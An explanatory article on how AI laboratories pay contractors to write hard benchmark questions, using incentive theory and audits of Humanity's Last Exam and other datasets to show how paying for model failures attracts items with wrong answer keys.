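# Paying contractors to write hard test questions for AI models: how to get items that are difficult, correct and honestly made

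## What laboratories buy from question writers, and why pay shapes it

AI laboratories, the companies that build large language models, pay outside people to write test questions that their current models get wrong. They use the questions to measure a model's abilities and train its successor. The writers include lawyers, doctors, physicists, programmers and graduate students, usually working as independent contractors through an intermediary. Laboratories want hard questions but can easily end up with incorrect ones, and which they get depends a good deal on how they pay.

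Two invented questions show the difference. In one, a club's rules require at least 14 clear days' notice of a general meeting, the meeting is on 20 May, and the model has to give the latest date on which the secretary can send the notice. The writer records 5 May as the answer. "Clear days" is a legal term that excludes both the day of the notice and the day of the meeting, so there must be 14 whole days between them, 6 May to 19 May. The model subtracts 14 from 20 and answers 6 May. This error is useful to the laboratory because it shows that the model missed a real feature of how such rules work.

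Another writer submits the same question with the meeting on 20 June, forgets what "clear" means, and records 6 June. The model answers 5 June, which is right, and the grading program marks it wrong. The two rows look alike in the laboratory's spreadsheet, because each shows a model answer that differs from the recorded one and is marked as a failure. Anyone can check these examples because they are far easier than the questions laboratories buy today, but the person reading the spreadsheet usually cannot check a question that is too hard for a current model.

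An *item* is one test question or prompt together with its answer key or grading rule. The *answer key* is the answer recorded as correct, which a person or program uses to grade the model. A *sound item* has a clear question and a correct key, so the May item is sound and the June item is not. A *writer* is a contractor paid to produce items, a *checker* is someone paid to judge or answer items that others wrote, and a *vendor* is a company that recruits and pays writers and checkers for a laboratory.

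Laboratories also pay for red-teaming, which means writing prompts meant to make a model misbehave, for instance by giving dangerous help or abusing the user. Each prompt comes with a rule about which responses count as a violation, rather than a right answer. Two advertisements from Mercor, one of the larger vendors, illustrate the two kinds of work. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks (standard test sets) that use real mineral exploration data. AITraining.jobs' *Bilingual German Generalist Expert* offers $48 to $52 an hour for writing and classifying German prompts that test how models handle sensitive topics. In both jobs, the buyer can count failures quickly but needs judgement to tell whether they are genuine, which depends on whether the answer key was right or the model really broke the rule.

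### From laboratory to checker

A laboratory that finds its model is weak at organic chemistry might order a batch of chemistry items from a vendor. The vendor advertises for chemists, screens them, and gives them instructions and access to a model to try their questions on. It then sends their questions to checkers, who are usually contractors too, and delivers the ones that pass to the laboratory. Some expert-written items end up in public benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, but many stay private.

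In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the journalist Tara Milutis calls the vendors "labor middlemen" and names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, with OpenAI and Meta among their customers. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the US. An AI system interviews applicants, and Mercor's staff then review the interviews. Contractors have no set hours; some work 10 a week and others 40 or more.

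Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* gives a fair idea of the work. It seeks people to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for an unnamed laboratory. The pay is $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week. Applicants need a master's degree, recent or in progress, or a bachelor's from a "prestigious institution" and two or three years' experience. They talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and then take a short paid assessment. Mercor can extend, shorten or end the project early depending on "needs and performance".

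Advertised pay varies widely. AITraining.jobs, a job board that checks vendors' listings every hour, put the median across the whole market at $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). Those figures cover transcription and simple labelling as well as expert work. The board's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 for coding roles. For roles open to US residents, its *The AI Training Rate Card* gives $90 for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming.

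Specialists can earn much more. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that platforms recruit professionals at $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product*, also citing Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI project that paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models. Not all of this work is question writing, but the same vendors recruit for all of it from the same pool of people.

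The choice of vendor can matter more than the field. These are median advertised hourly rates from the AITraining.jobs rate card of 4 December 2026:

| Field | Best-paying vendor | Worst-paying vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
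| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Advertised rates differ partly because vendors hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the highest-paying vendor advertises more than four times the rate of the lowest-paying vendor for a typical kind of work.

All of these are advertised rates, which don't show how much contractors earn in total. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists waiting for work and unpaid training time among the reasons US data workers struggle to make ends meet. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or less than three hours' work at the market's median advertised rate. This average could reflect a few people earning $150 an hour and many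 who log only an hour or two, but it is far below a full-time professional salary.

### What the buyer cannot see

Someone paying these rates has two problems that economists named long before there were language models to test.

Moral hazard is the problem that the payer cannot see how much effort the worker puts in once hired. The writer of the June item could have spent two minutes looking up "clear days" but didn't, and the laboratory sees only a date in a column. If the writer had guessed 5 June instead, the item would have been sound, but the laboratory still wouldn't have known that the answer was a guess.

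Adverse selection happens before hiring, when the payer cannot tell good workers from bad ones and the terms on offer affect who applies. For example, a careful geophysicist may apply alongside another with the same degree who plans to paste in whatever a chatbot produces. A contract that pays a flat sum for every item a model fails appeals most to people who can produce such items with little effort, including those who don't care whether the answer key is right.

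Choosing good question writers and keeping them careful are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do little for the other. Mercor's interview and paid assessment are aimed at selection, but a candidate who is careful during the test can still be careless in the three months after it.

### When only half the job is measurable

The textbook answer to moral hazard is to pay for results instead of time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that when a job has several parts and the payer can measure only some of them, incentive pay affects which parts workers focus on as well as how hard they work. For example, if a factory pays by the piece and quality is harder to measure than volume, workers turn out more pieces of lower quality.

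Question writing fits this pattern closely. A laboratory can run a model on an item and compare its output with the answer key in minutes and at little cost, but checking whether the key is right may take a second expert, whose judgement is also uncertain.

The algebra is short. Let t₁ be the effort a writer puts into finding questions that defeat the models, and t₂ the effort put into getting the key right. The laboratory gets a benefit B(t₁, t₂), and the writer bears a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The laboratory observes only

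x = t₁ + ε,

where ε is random noise with variance σ² (a model may stumble on an easy question or guess a hard one). It observes nothing about t₂. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus on what the laboratory can measure:

w = αx + β.

The writer chooses both efforts to maximise

αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ².

The last term is a risk premium, the amount a writer with risk aversion r would give up to remove the uncertainty in the bonus. The writer therefore works on hardness until the marginal cost of effort equals α. Nobody pays for work on the answer key, so the writer stops working on it once any more effort would have a cost.

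Which bonus is best? The fixed sum β only moves money between the two parties, so it drops out, and the best α is the one that maximises B − C − ½rα²σ². Write B₁ and B₂ for the value of a little more of each effort, C₁₁ and C₂₂ for how fast each effort becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ for how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other. Then

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

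If the writer had only one task, the numerator would be just B₁, the value of hardness. The term B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ is the value of the care lost because of the bonus. It grows when correct keys matter more and when the two tasks compete more for the writer's hours. A noisier measure or a more risk-averse writer raises the denominator, which reduces the bonus further.

Some made-up numbers help. Let the writer's cost be

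C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂.

The first three terms represent how effort on either task gets more tiring the more the writer has already done of both. The last two represent the writer's satisfaction in doing the job decently, which leads the writer to do some of each task even without a bonus. We assume that a unit of effort on hardness is worth 3 to the laboratory and a unit of care over the answer key is worth 6, and we ignore risk.

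| Bonus α | Effort on hardness | Effort on the key | Benefit to the laboratory | Benefit minus writer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 36 | 54 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Measured hardness triples from the top of the table to the bottom, but the laboratory gains nothing, because the lost care exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and the writer is working harder. A laboratory that tracked only model failures would wrongly judge the bonus a great success. The formula gives a best bonus of 3 − 6 × ½ = 0. If care were worth only 2 a unit, the best bonus would be 3 − 2 × ½ = 2, a moderate amount. Under this theory, the right bonus for model failures depends on how much correctness matters and how much the bonus reduces it.

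Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be the best linear contract, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. This holds if attention is interchangeable between tasks, the work is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured part, and people will put in a certain amount of work without extra reward. Under these conditions, any positive bonus pulls all attention to the measured task, while a worker with no bonus doesn't mind how the time is split and will follow instructions. The result partly applies to question writing, because an item with a wrong key is close to worthless however hard it looks. It doesn't fully apply, because a writer who spends no time checking will still get plenty of keys right.

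The most doubtful assumption is that writers will take some care without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers want to teach some higher-order thinking even when nobody pays them extra to do so. A similar assumption seems plausible for a committed specialist writing about a subject they love, but perhaps less so for someone working for three vendors to pay the rent. If writers take care only when paid for it, removing the bonus for difficulty will get the laboratory easier items with equally bad answer keys.

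The article's evidence also comes from other industries, not from question writing. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but they could have other explanations.

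Holmstrom and Milgrom find that strong incentives suit independent contractors, by which they mean people who own the asset their work builds up, as a franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's future. Item writers are nominally contractors, but the lasting value of a correct key goes to the laboratory. By the logic of the model they look more like employees, for whom the recommended bonus is weak or zero. The market's hourly rates are also less flat than they appear. A vendor that keeps or drops people according to "performance", and counts model failures as performance, has created a strong incentive for the measurable half of the job without writing a bonus into the contract.

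Two other remedies follow from the same model. The payer can measure the neglected task better, as factories that pay by the piece often do by inspecting quality closely. Or it can split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on weak ones. Having separate writers and checkers is roughly this kind of split, though the checker's care is also hard for the laboratory to see.

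### Hard, correct, not gamed

The two ways of spending an hour considered so far are both honest, but a writer can also cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom recount that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught passing answers from a statewide test to students to improve her own performance rating. This effort could raise scores without teaching the students anything. A question writer can similarly copy an obscure question from a textbook, word a question so that it misleads, or enter an answer key that the writer knows is wrong. If g is effort of this kind, the laboratory observes x = t₁ + g + ε, and the same bonus rewards both t₁ and g. A writer who thinks only of the money will choose whichever is easier.

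Questions that are honestly difficult are getting more expensive to write. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that a linguist who wrote tasks for OpenAI could produce three or four a week that defeated the company's o3 model, but only one or two that defeated its successor GPT-5, released in summer 2025. At $50 an hour for a 20-hour week, the cost per task rose from roughly $250–$330 to $500–$1,000. Models have improved a great deal since. A question with a wrong answer key costs no more to write than it did then, and it defeats even the most capable model, because the correct answer is marked wrong.

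A laboratory therefore wants items that meet three conditions. An item should be *hard*, meaning that current models fail it because they lack some knowledge or skill. It should be *correct*, meaning sound in the sense above. It should also be *not gamed*, meaning that the writer made it difficult through the work the laboratory meant to buy, without copying, trickery or collusion with the checker. A laboratory can run the models and see within minutes whether they fail. To establish correctness, it needs someone who knows the subject. To rule out gaming, it often needs to know how the item was written, which the finished item may not show.

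## Deciding which items earn payment

A laboratory has to tell its writers what counts as a hard item. The simplest rule is a *model-failure test*, which accepts an item only if chosen AI models answer it incorrectly. This test filters for difficulty well enough, but it is a bad sole condition for payment because, as models improve, a growing share of the items that pass will have wrong answer keys.

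### Running a model-failure test

The buyer first chooses which models to test the questions on. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ran each text-only question through six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each question with an image through four. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the six, also graded the models' answers against the key. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

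Guessing matters more than one might expect. Suppose six models know nothing about a question and guess independently among five options. The chance that all six miss is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so a rule that demanded six failures would throw out about three-quarters of such questions. Allowing one hit raises the pass rate to 66%, and with ten options it rises to 89%. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged writers to change details such as the number of options. (Real models often fall for the same wrong option, so the percentages are only rough.)

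A writer can also get an item accepted by luck, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. A model that solves an item half the time will fail a single run half the time. If the buyer requires four failures in a row, the item will pass only about 6% of the time. Phan and colleagues later ran their filtering models on the finished benchmark, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These scores are low, but the models had already failed nearly all of the questions once.

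A writer who gets many tries can also pass a difficulty check by luck. If a model solves an item 90% of the time, submitting ten trivial rewordings gives a 65% chance of at least one failure, even though the question is no harder. A sensible buyer therefore reruns the final wording several times after submission.

The grader can also mark a correct answer wrong, so that a writer is paid for a question the model got right. Reading-comprehension tests, where the model answers with a phrase from a passage, are often graded with a word-overlap score called F1. It combines the share of the model's words that appear in the key with the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. If the key is "Paris" and the model answers "capital city of France, Paris", the two shares are 1/5 and 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 33%. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question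 Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) counted any score below 40% as a failure, so this correct answer would have earned the writer a bonus. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading* (2022) reports trouble with the same metric. Using a language model as the grader removes the crudest of these mistakes, but Humanity's Last Exam still instructs its reviewers to double-check that the model was wrong.

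The last step is for a person to confirm that the item is sound, and it was part of the process from the beginning.

### Adversarial NLI and the validated error rate

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced the procedure in *Adversarial NLI*. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a short passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each worker a passage and one of the three verdicts. The worker wrote a statement to fit the verdict and immediately saw the probability the model gave each verdict. If the model's verdict was wrong, the job was done. Otherwise the worker tried again with another statement, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later rounds.

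Nie and colleagues had two workers other than the writer judge each statement that fooled the model, and a third broke any tie. They discarded statements on which the writer and the verifiers still disagreed. They paid writers a standard rate, plus a bonus only if the model failed and the verifiers agreed with the writer.

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed model errors | Share confirmed | Average time per confirmed error |
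|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 284 seconds |

Across all three rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the models' apparent failures, even though the writers knew that others would check their work. The confirmed share fell after the first round, when a stronger model replaced the first one. This would be expected if the stronger model was marked wrong less often on good items but just as often on bad ones. However, three rounds are limited evidence, and the passages changed as well.

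Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of confirmed and unconfirmed failures, and the confirmed ones were much more useful. In the later rounds, models trained on the unconfirmed failures did no better than chance. An expert reviewed 500 confirmed items from each round and found only 3–4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

By 2022, validation was part of the score in a competition on Dynabench, an online platform for collecting questions that models fail. DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) sets out the rules. Each team submitted 100 reading-comprehension questions, which an expert then validated. The prize went to the team with the highest "validated model error rate", in effect the share of its questions that fooled the model and also passed validation. A valid question had exactly one right answer in the passage and didn't ask about the passage's layout ("What is the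 third word?"). Teams also had to explain each question that fooled the model and avoid near-duplicates.

Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, report a model error rate of 62% before validation, which put them in first place. They spent 5 to 10 minutes on each passage, looking for decoys (a second person, for a question that asks "who"), confusing grammar and hidden arithmetic. While testing how the model behaved, they also entered a garbled question about Tweedledum and Tweedledee and gave "September 2004" as the answer. The interface displayed "You fooled the model!", so without validation that question would have counted as much as their best one.

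### Why the filter collects wrong keys

Suppose writers submit 1,000 items, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. The models match a wrong key only 2% of the time, when they happen to make the same mistake as the writer, and they solve 90% of the sound items. The test then removes one of the 50 wrong-key items and 855 of the 950 sound items. The laboratory ends up with 144 items, and 49 of them (34%) have wrong keys.

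In general, let w be the share of submissions with wrong keys, m the chance that the models match a wrong key, and s the share of sound items that they solve. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is

w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − s)].

Better models raise s and leave the rest much as it was:

| Sound items the models solve | Wrong-key survivors | Sound survivors | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
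|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 95 | 34% |
| 97% | 49 | 28.5 | 63% |
| 99% | 49 | 9.5 | 84% |

The writers are equally careful in the first and last rows. When the models solve 97% of sound items, keeping wrong keys down to 10% of survivors would require the writers to get only about one key in 300 wrong, and few people are that accurate at the limits of their own subject.

The 5% and 2% figures are invented, and the example understates the problem in at least one way. It assumes that writers make as many mistakes on easy items as on hard ones, but they probably make more on the hard ones, which are the most likely to get through. Making the test stricter by adding models or requiring more failures doesn't help either, because it removes more sound items but few of those with wrong answer keys.

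Something similar happens with real data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets and used an algorithm to remove the items that were easy for a given model. They repeated this with 18 models. The remaining items were disproportionately ones whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. As Phang and colleagues point out, disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a label is wrong, but the filtering made comparisons between models depend on the most contentious labels. The filter alone produced this effect, since nobody had been paid to write items that models would get wrong.

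### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case of paying for questions is Humanity's Last Exam, built by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. CAIS's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, with those who had the most accepted questions listed first. CAIS told writers to avoid trick questions and warned that a question was probably too easy if a randomly chosen undergraduate could understand what it was asking.

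Only 550 questions could win money, so most contributors who earned a reward got authorship, which depended on having a question accepted. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, shows that review reduced these to 6,000 candidates. The final public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a private set to detect models that have memorised the public one.

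The reviewers had graduate degrees, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Organisers and selected reviewers then chose the best questions in a second round. Phan and colleagues estimated that each review would take three to five minutes, and didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five. In the first round, reviewers graded questions from 0 to 5, mainly on difficulty, originality and how much revision they needed. A reviewer who doubted the answer could choose a separate "Unsure" option.

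Five minutes may be enough to see that a chemistry question is at graduate level, but it is seldom enough to work out the answer. Every question had to defeat the models, and the organisers added human review because they knew a question could do that without testing advanced knowledge. But reviewers did not have to solve the questions, so an honest contributor with a wrong answer key could easily pass both stages.

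Selecting questions that models fail can produce a large error rate even if few contributors are careless. Suppose only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, and models were marked wrong on 98% of those. About 2,060 of the 13,000 questions sent for review, or 16%, would then have wrong keys. This estimate is crude, partly because some attempts must have been repeated tries at the same question.

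### Three audits, three numbers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that the models would get wrong, which it thought had encouraged "gotcha" questions.

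One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it would be noble. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. A model that answers with a gas from those tables is marked wrong, and a laboratory would probably learn little from that result.

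The organisers responded in a revised version of their paper. They had audited two samples of 300 questions. They used the first to find and remove common types of faulty question, and the second to estimate the remaining expert disagreement rate, which was 15.4% for the whole public set. They commissioned a further review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, that rate would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's.

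Phan and colleagues argue that the difference matters because a single reviewer can be wrong. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find. Phan and colleagues also say that 18% is in line with other expert-level benchmarks, and note that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

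The first argument is a good one, because a buyer who rejects items on a single objection will lose some that are sound. The comparison with physicians is less reassuring, because doctors can reasonably disagree about how to treat a patient, while the exam's questions were supposed to have unambiguous and easily verifiable answers. If qualified people still disagree about an answer after hearing the author's defence, the question may be interesting, but it isn't a good basis for marking a model wrong.

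*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent audit and the most thorough, covering all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately, several models attempted each item eight times, and in-house experts at the technology company Alibaba made the final decision. The in-house experts accepted 668 items unchanged. For flawed items that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the knowledge or evidence to decide.

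One repaired item concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The contributor's answer was less than 1, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. But the acceptance rule compares the probabilities the two models assign, and their ratio is exactly 1 when the models are identical. Before the repair, a model that understood the algorithm would have been marked wrong.

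The three audits looked at different questions and counted different things:

| Audit | Questions covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published research directly contradicts | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers experts still dispute after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
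| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Items accepted unchanged, repaired or left uncertain | 668, 1,143 and 689 |

Of the exam's 2,500 items, 1,832 (73%) fell outside the accepted group of 668, but about half of those had fully valid answers. Some of the repairs fixed only the worked solution or the notation. The remaining answers, roughly 900 or a little over a third of the exam, were either wrong or impossible for the auditors to confirm. An "uncertain" rating can mean that the auditors lacked the right specialist.

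After the repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% on text-only items where the question or the key needed correcting, and the other models gained 30 points or more. On the whole text-only set, GPT-5.2 went from 33% to 43%. The auditors used models to find suspicious items and suggest repairs, which could pull the corrected keys towards answers that models already give. Even so, gains of this size suggest that many of the answers originally marked wrong were right.

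### What writers produce when failure pays

Wrong answer keys are only one of the problems. Kaushik and colleagues ran a randomised experiment to test how trying to fool a model changes the questions people write. They recruited 984 workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 741 wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool ELECTRA, and the rest wrote questions with no model involved. Each writer earned $0.75 for five questions. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it every time doubled their pay.

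The bonus depended only on whether the model failed. Other workers validated about a fifth of the questions, and if at least 20% of a writer's validated questions were bad, the researchers discarded all of that writer's work.

The writers soon learned which questions earned payment. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 587 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "what", compared with 416 of the ordinary questions. Only 50 began with "when", compared with 148. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers asked for them less often. In samples of 100, 11 of the questions that fooled BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. A few writers ignored the instructions altogether, including one who asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage".

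These changes affected what models learned from the questions. Models trained on adversarial questions (those written to fool a model) usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, but mostly did worse on 12 outside test sets. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of the 12 after training on ordinary questions, by more than 10 percentage points on 6. On a biomedical set, it got 35% of answers exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 24% after training on those that had fooled it.

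A random sample of all the adversarial group's questions also tended to make better training material than the questions that had fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues take this to mean that trying to fool a model matters more than succeeding. Another possible explanation is that the questions that fooled the model included a higher share of bad ones, as the selection arithmetic predicts. The experiment didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

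These were small models by today's standards, and the study concerned training more than testing. It still shows a problem that confirming the answer key can't solve, because a set of questions can have correct answers and still include too many "what" questions. A laboratory that buys only the items its model fails will get a lopsided picture of the subject. If it wants training data, it may also want to pay something for honest attempts that the model solved.

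### Which models to test against

Items chosen because one model failed them are also unfair to that model. In the third round of Nie and colleagues' study, writers worked against versions of a model called RoBERTa, which then scored 20% on that round's test set. The older model BERT, trained on the same first two rounds, scored 33%, which is what guessing would give. On a standard test of the same skill, RoBERTa scored 93% and BERT 91%, so someone with only the adversarial results would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

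Phang and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. When they filtered a dataset using one model, scores fell most for other models built from the same base. Rankings also changed with the choice of filter. On one dataset, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, with chance at 33%. With scores so close together, a few items could change the rankings. Phang and colleagues had only two datasets of questions that people had written against a model. Both showed signs of the same bias, but the researchers are cautious about drawing conclusions from so few.

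If a laboratory pays only for items that its own model gets wrong, the effect depends on how it uses them. Such items are useful for finding weaknesses in that model in order to fix them. In a comparison with a competitor's model, they put the laboratory's own model at a disadvantage. In a comparison with the laboratory's next model, they exaggerate the improvement, because they were chosen so that the old model would score close to zero.

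Selecting items because a model fails them puts that model at a disadvantage in the final ranking. Using several models from different developers spreads this disadvantage among them. Nie and colleagues did a limited version of this in their later rounds, choosing at random from several versions of the same model so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of one. But each extra model that must fail an item makes the test stricter, which raises the proportion of accepted items with wrong answer keys. A laboratory that mainly wants a fair ranking should also buy some items without testing them on any model first.

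### Paying only for confirmed failures

The bonus that Nie and colleagues used in 2019 is a *joint bonus*: the writer receives it only if an item defeats the models and a checker confirms that it is sound. Humanity's Last Exam also had both parts on paper, but its checks were too brief to establish that the keys were right. (The organisers later added a bounty for people who reported errors.)

How good do the checks have to be? Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bonus is $100 and that a sound draft defeats the models 10% of the time, while a draft with a wrong key does so 98% of the time. Suppose also that checkers approve 95% of the sound items they see. The average bonus for each draft is then:

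| Payment rule | Sound draft | Wrong-key draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure alone | $10.00 | $98.00 |
| Joint bonus, checkers catch 80% of wrong keys | $9.50 | $19.60 |
| Joint bonus, checkers catch 95% of wrong keys | $9.50 | $4.90 |

If writers are paid only for model failure, a draft with a wrong key can expect to earn almost ten times as much as a sound one. A joint bonus with mediocre checking is a big improvement, but it still pays twice as much for the wrong key. The sound draft earns more only when checkers catch more than about 90% of wrong keys, and that threshold rises to about 97% if the models solve 97% of sound items. Most writers aren't trying to submit wrong keys, but they face these odds when deciding whether to spend another hour checking an answer.

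A laboratory should pay for difficulty only when the models have failed the item and someone with enough time to work out the answer has confirmed that the item is sound.

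## Setting the writer's pay

A writer can spend two days on a promising idea and then watch the model solve it in seconds. Under some contracts the laboratory pays for those two days, and under others the writer does. Most contracts use one of these schemes or a mixture of them:

| Scheme | What it rewards | Who bears the cost of a failed item | What it tempts writers to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time logged | The buyer | Work slowly or log idle time |
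| Pay per accepted item | Whatever the acceptance rule measures | The writer | Hurry, and submit many weak drafts |
| Fixed pay plus a bonus | Time, plus whatever triggers the bonus | Both | Neglect anything the bonus leaves out |
| Prizes for the best items | Beating the other writers | Mostly the writer | Gamble on unusual items, or stay away |

Mercor pays some mathematics contractors by the hour and others by the item. Its *Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist* role offers $61 to $77 an hour for writing or verifying multiple-choice questions. Its *IMO Experts* role, aimed at people with experience of mathematics competitions, pays for each problem or review that passes. The fee depends on difficulty, the quality of the solution and "overall efficiency", and weekly pay is not capped.

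Hourly pay suits work in which nobody knows beforehand which ideas will succeed, because a writer can drop a bad idea without losing money. A writer paid per item has a reason to submit it anyway. Mao, Kamar and colleagues warn in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that paying by the task may also make people work faster but less accurately. An hourly rate doesn't entirely remove the pressure to hurry. Another advert from Mercor, for writing problems that use diagrams and graphs, offers pay starting at $72 an hour and promotion for "task quality and throughput".

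### What FrontierMath paid

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning, combined flat and per-question pay for the benchmark that became FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)* offered full-time writers a flat $2,000 a month, plus $300 for each of the easiest questions that met its criteria and up to $1,000 for each of the hardest. Epoch AI expected a full-time writer to earn about $10,000 a month. Earning the other $8,000 in bonuses would take 8 questions at the top rate or about 27 at the bottom rate. A full-time writer who earned no bonuses would have made less than $12 an hour.

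Epoch AI based the bonus on standard difficulty criteria, which it promised to share before anyone signed a contract. This is better for writers than paying only for questions that models fail, because they can estimate what a question will earn before they start, and they won't lose the fee if a new model is released that week.

The arrangement for checking looks weaker. Writers also had to review each other's questions, but the advert mentions no separate payment for this. Checking a colleague's proof took time away from writing questions worth several hundred dollars each, which is the multitask problem again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the institute released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The pay scheme gave writers little reason to look for mistakes, but it may not have contributed much to these errors. Mistakes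 are easy to miss when a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days.

For a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI bases the fee on how much work the whole package will take. The package includes a program that checks proposed solutions, and the complexity of that program usually determines the fee. Paying for the work makes sense here because Epoch AI has evidence that a problem is difficult before it offers a contract. At least two professional mathematicians must already have tried and failed to solve it.

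### Does paying more get better work?

In two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Mason and Watts found that workers did more work when paid more, but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, the habit of judging a price against the first figure one sees. When they asked workers afterwards what the job should pay, those on higher rates named higher figures, so the extra money didn't make them feel any better paid. Paying by quota, where workers earned money only for finishing a whole batch, produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate for each piece.

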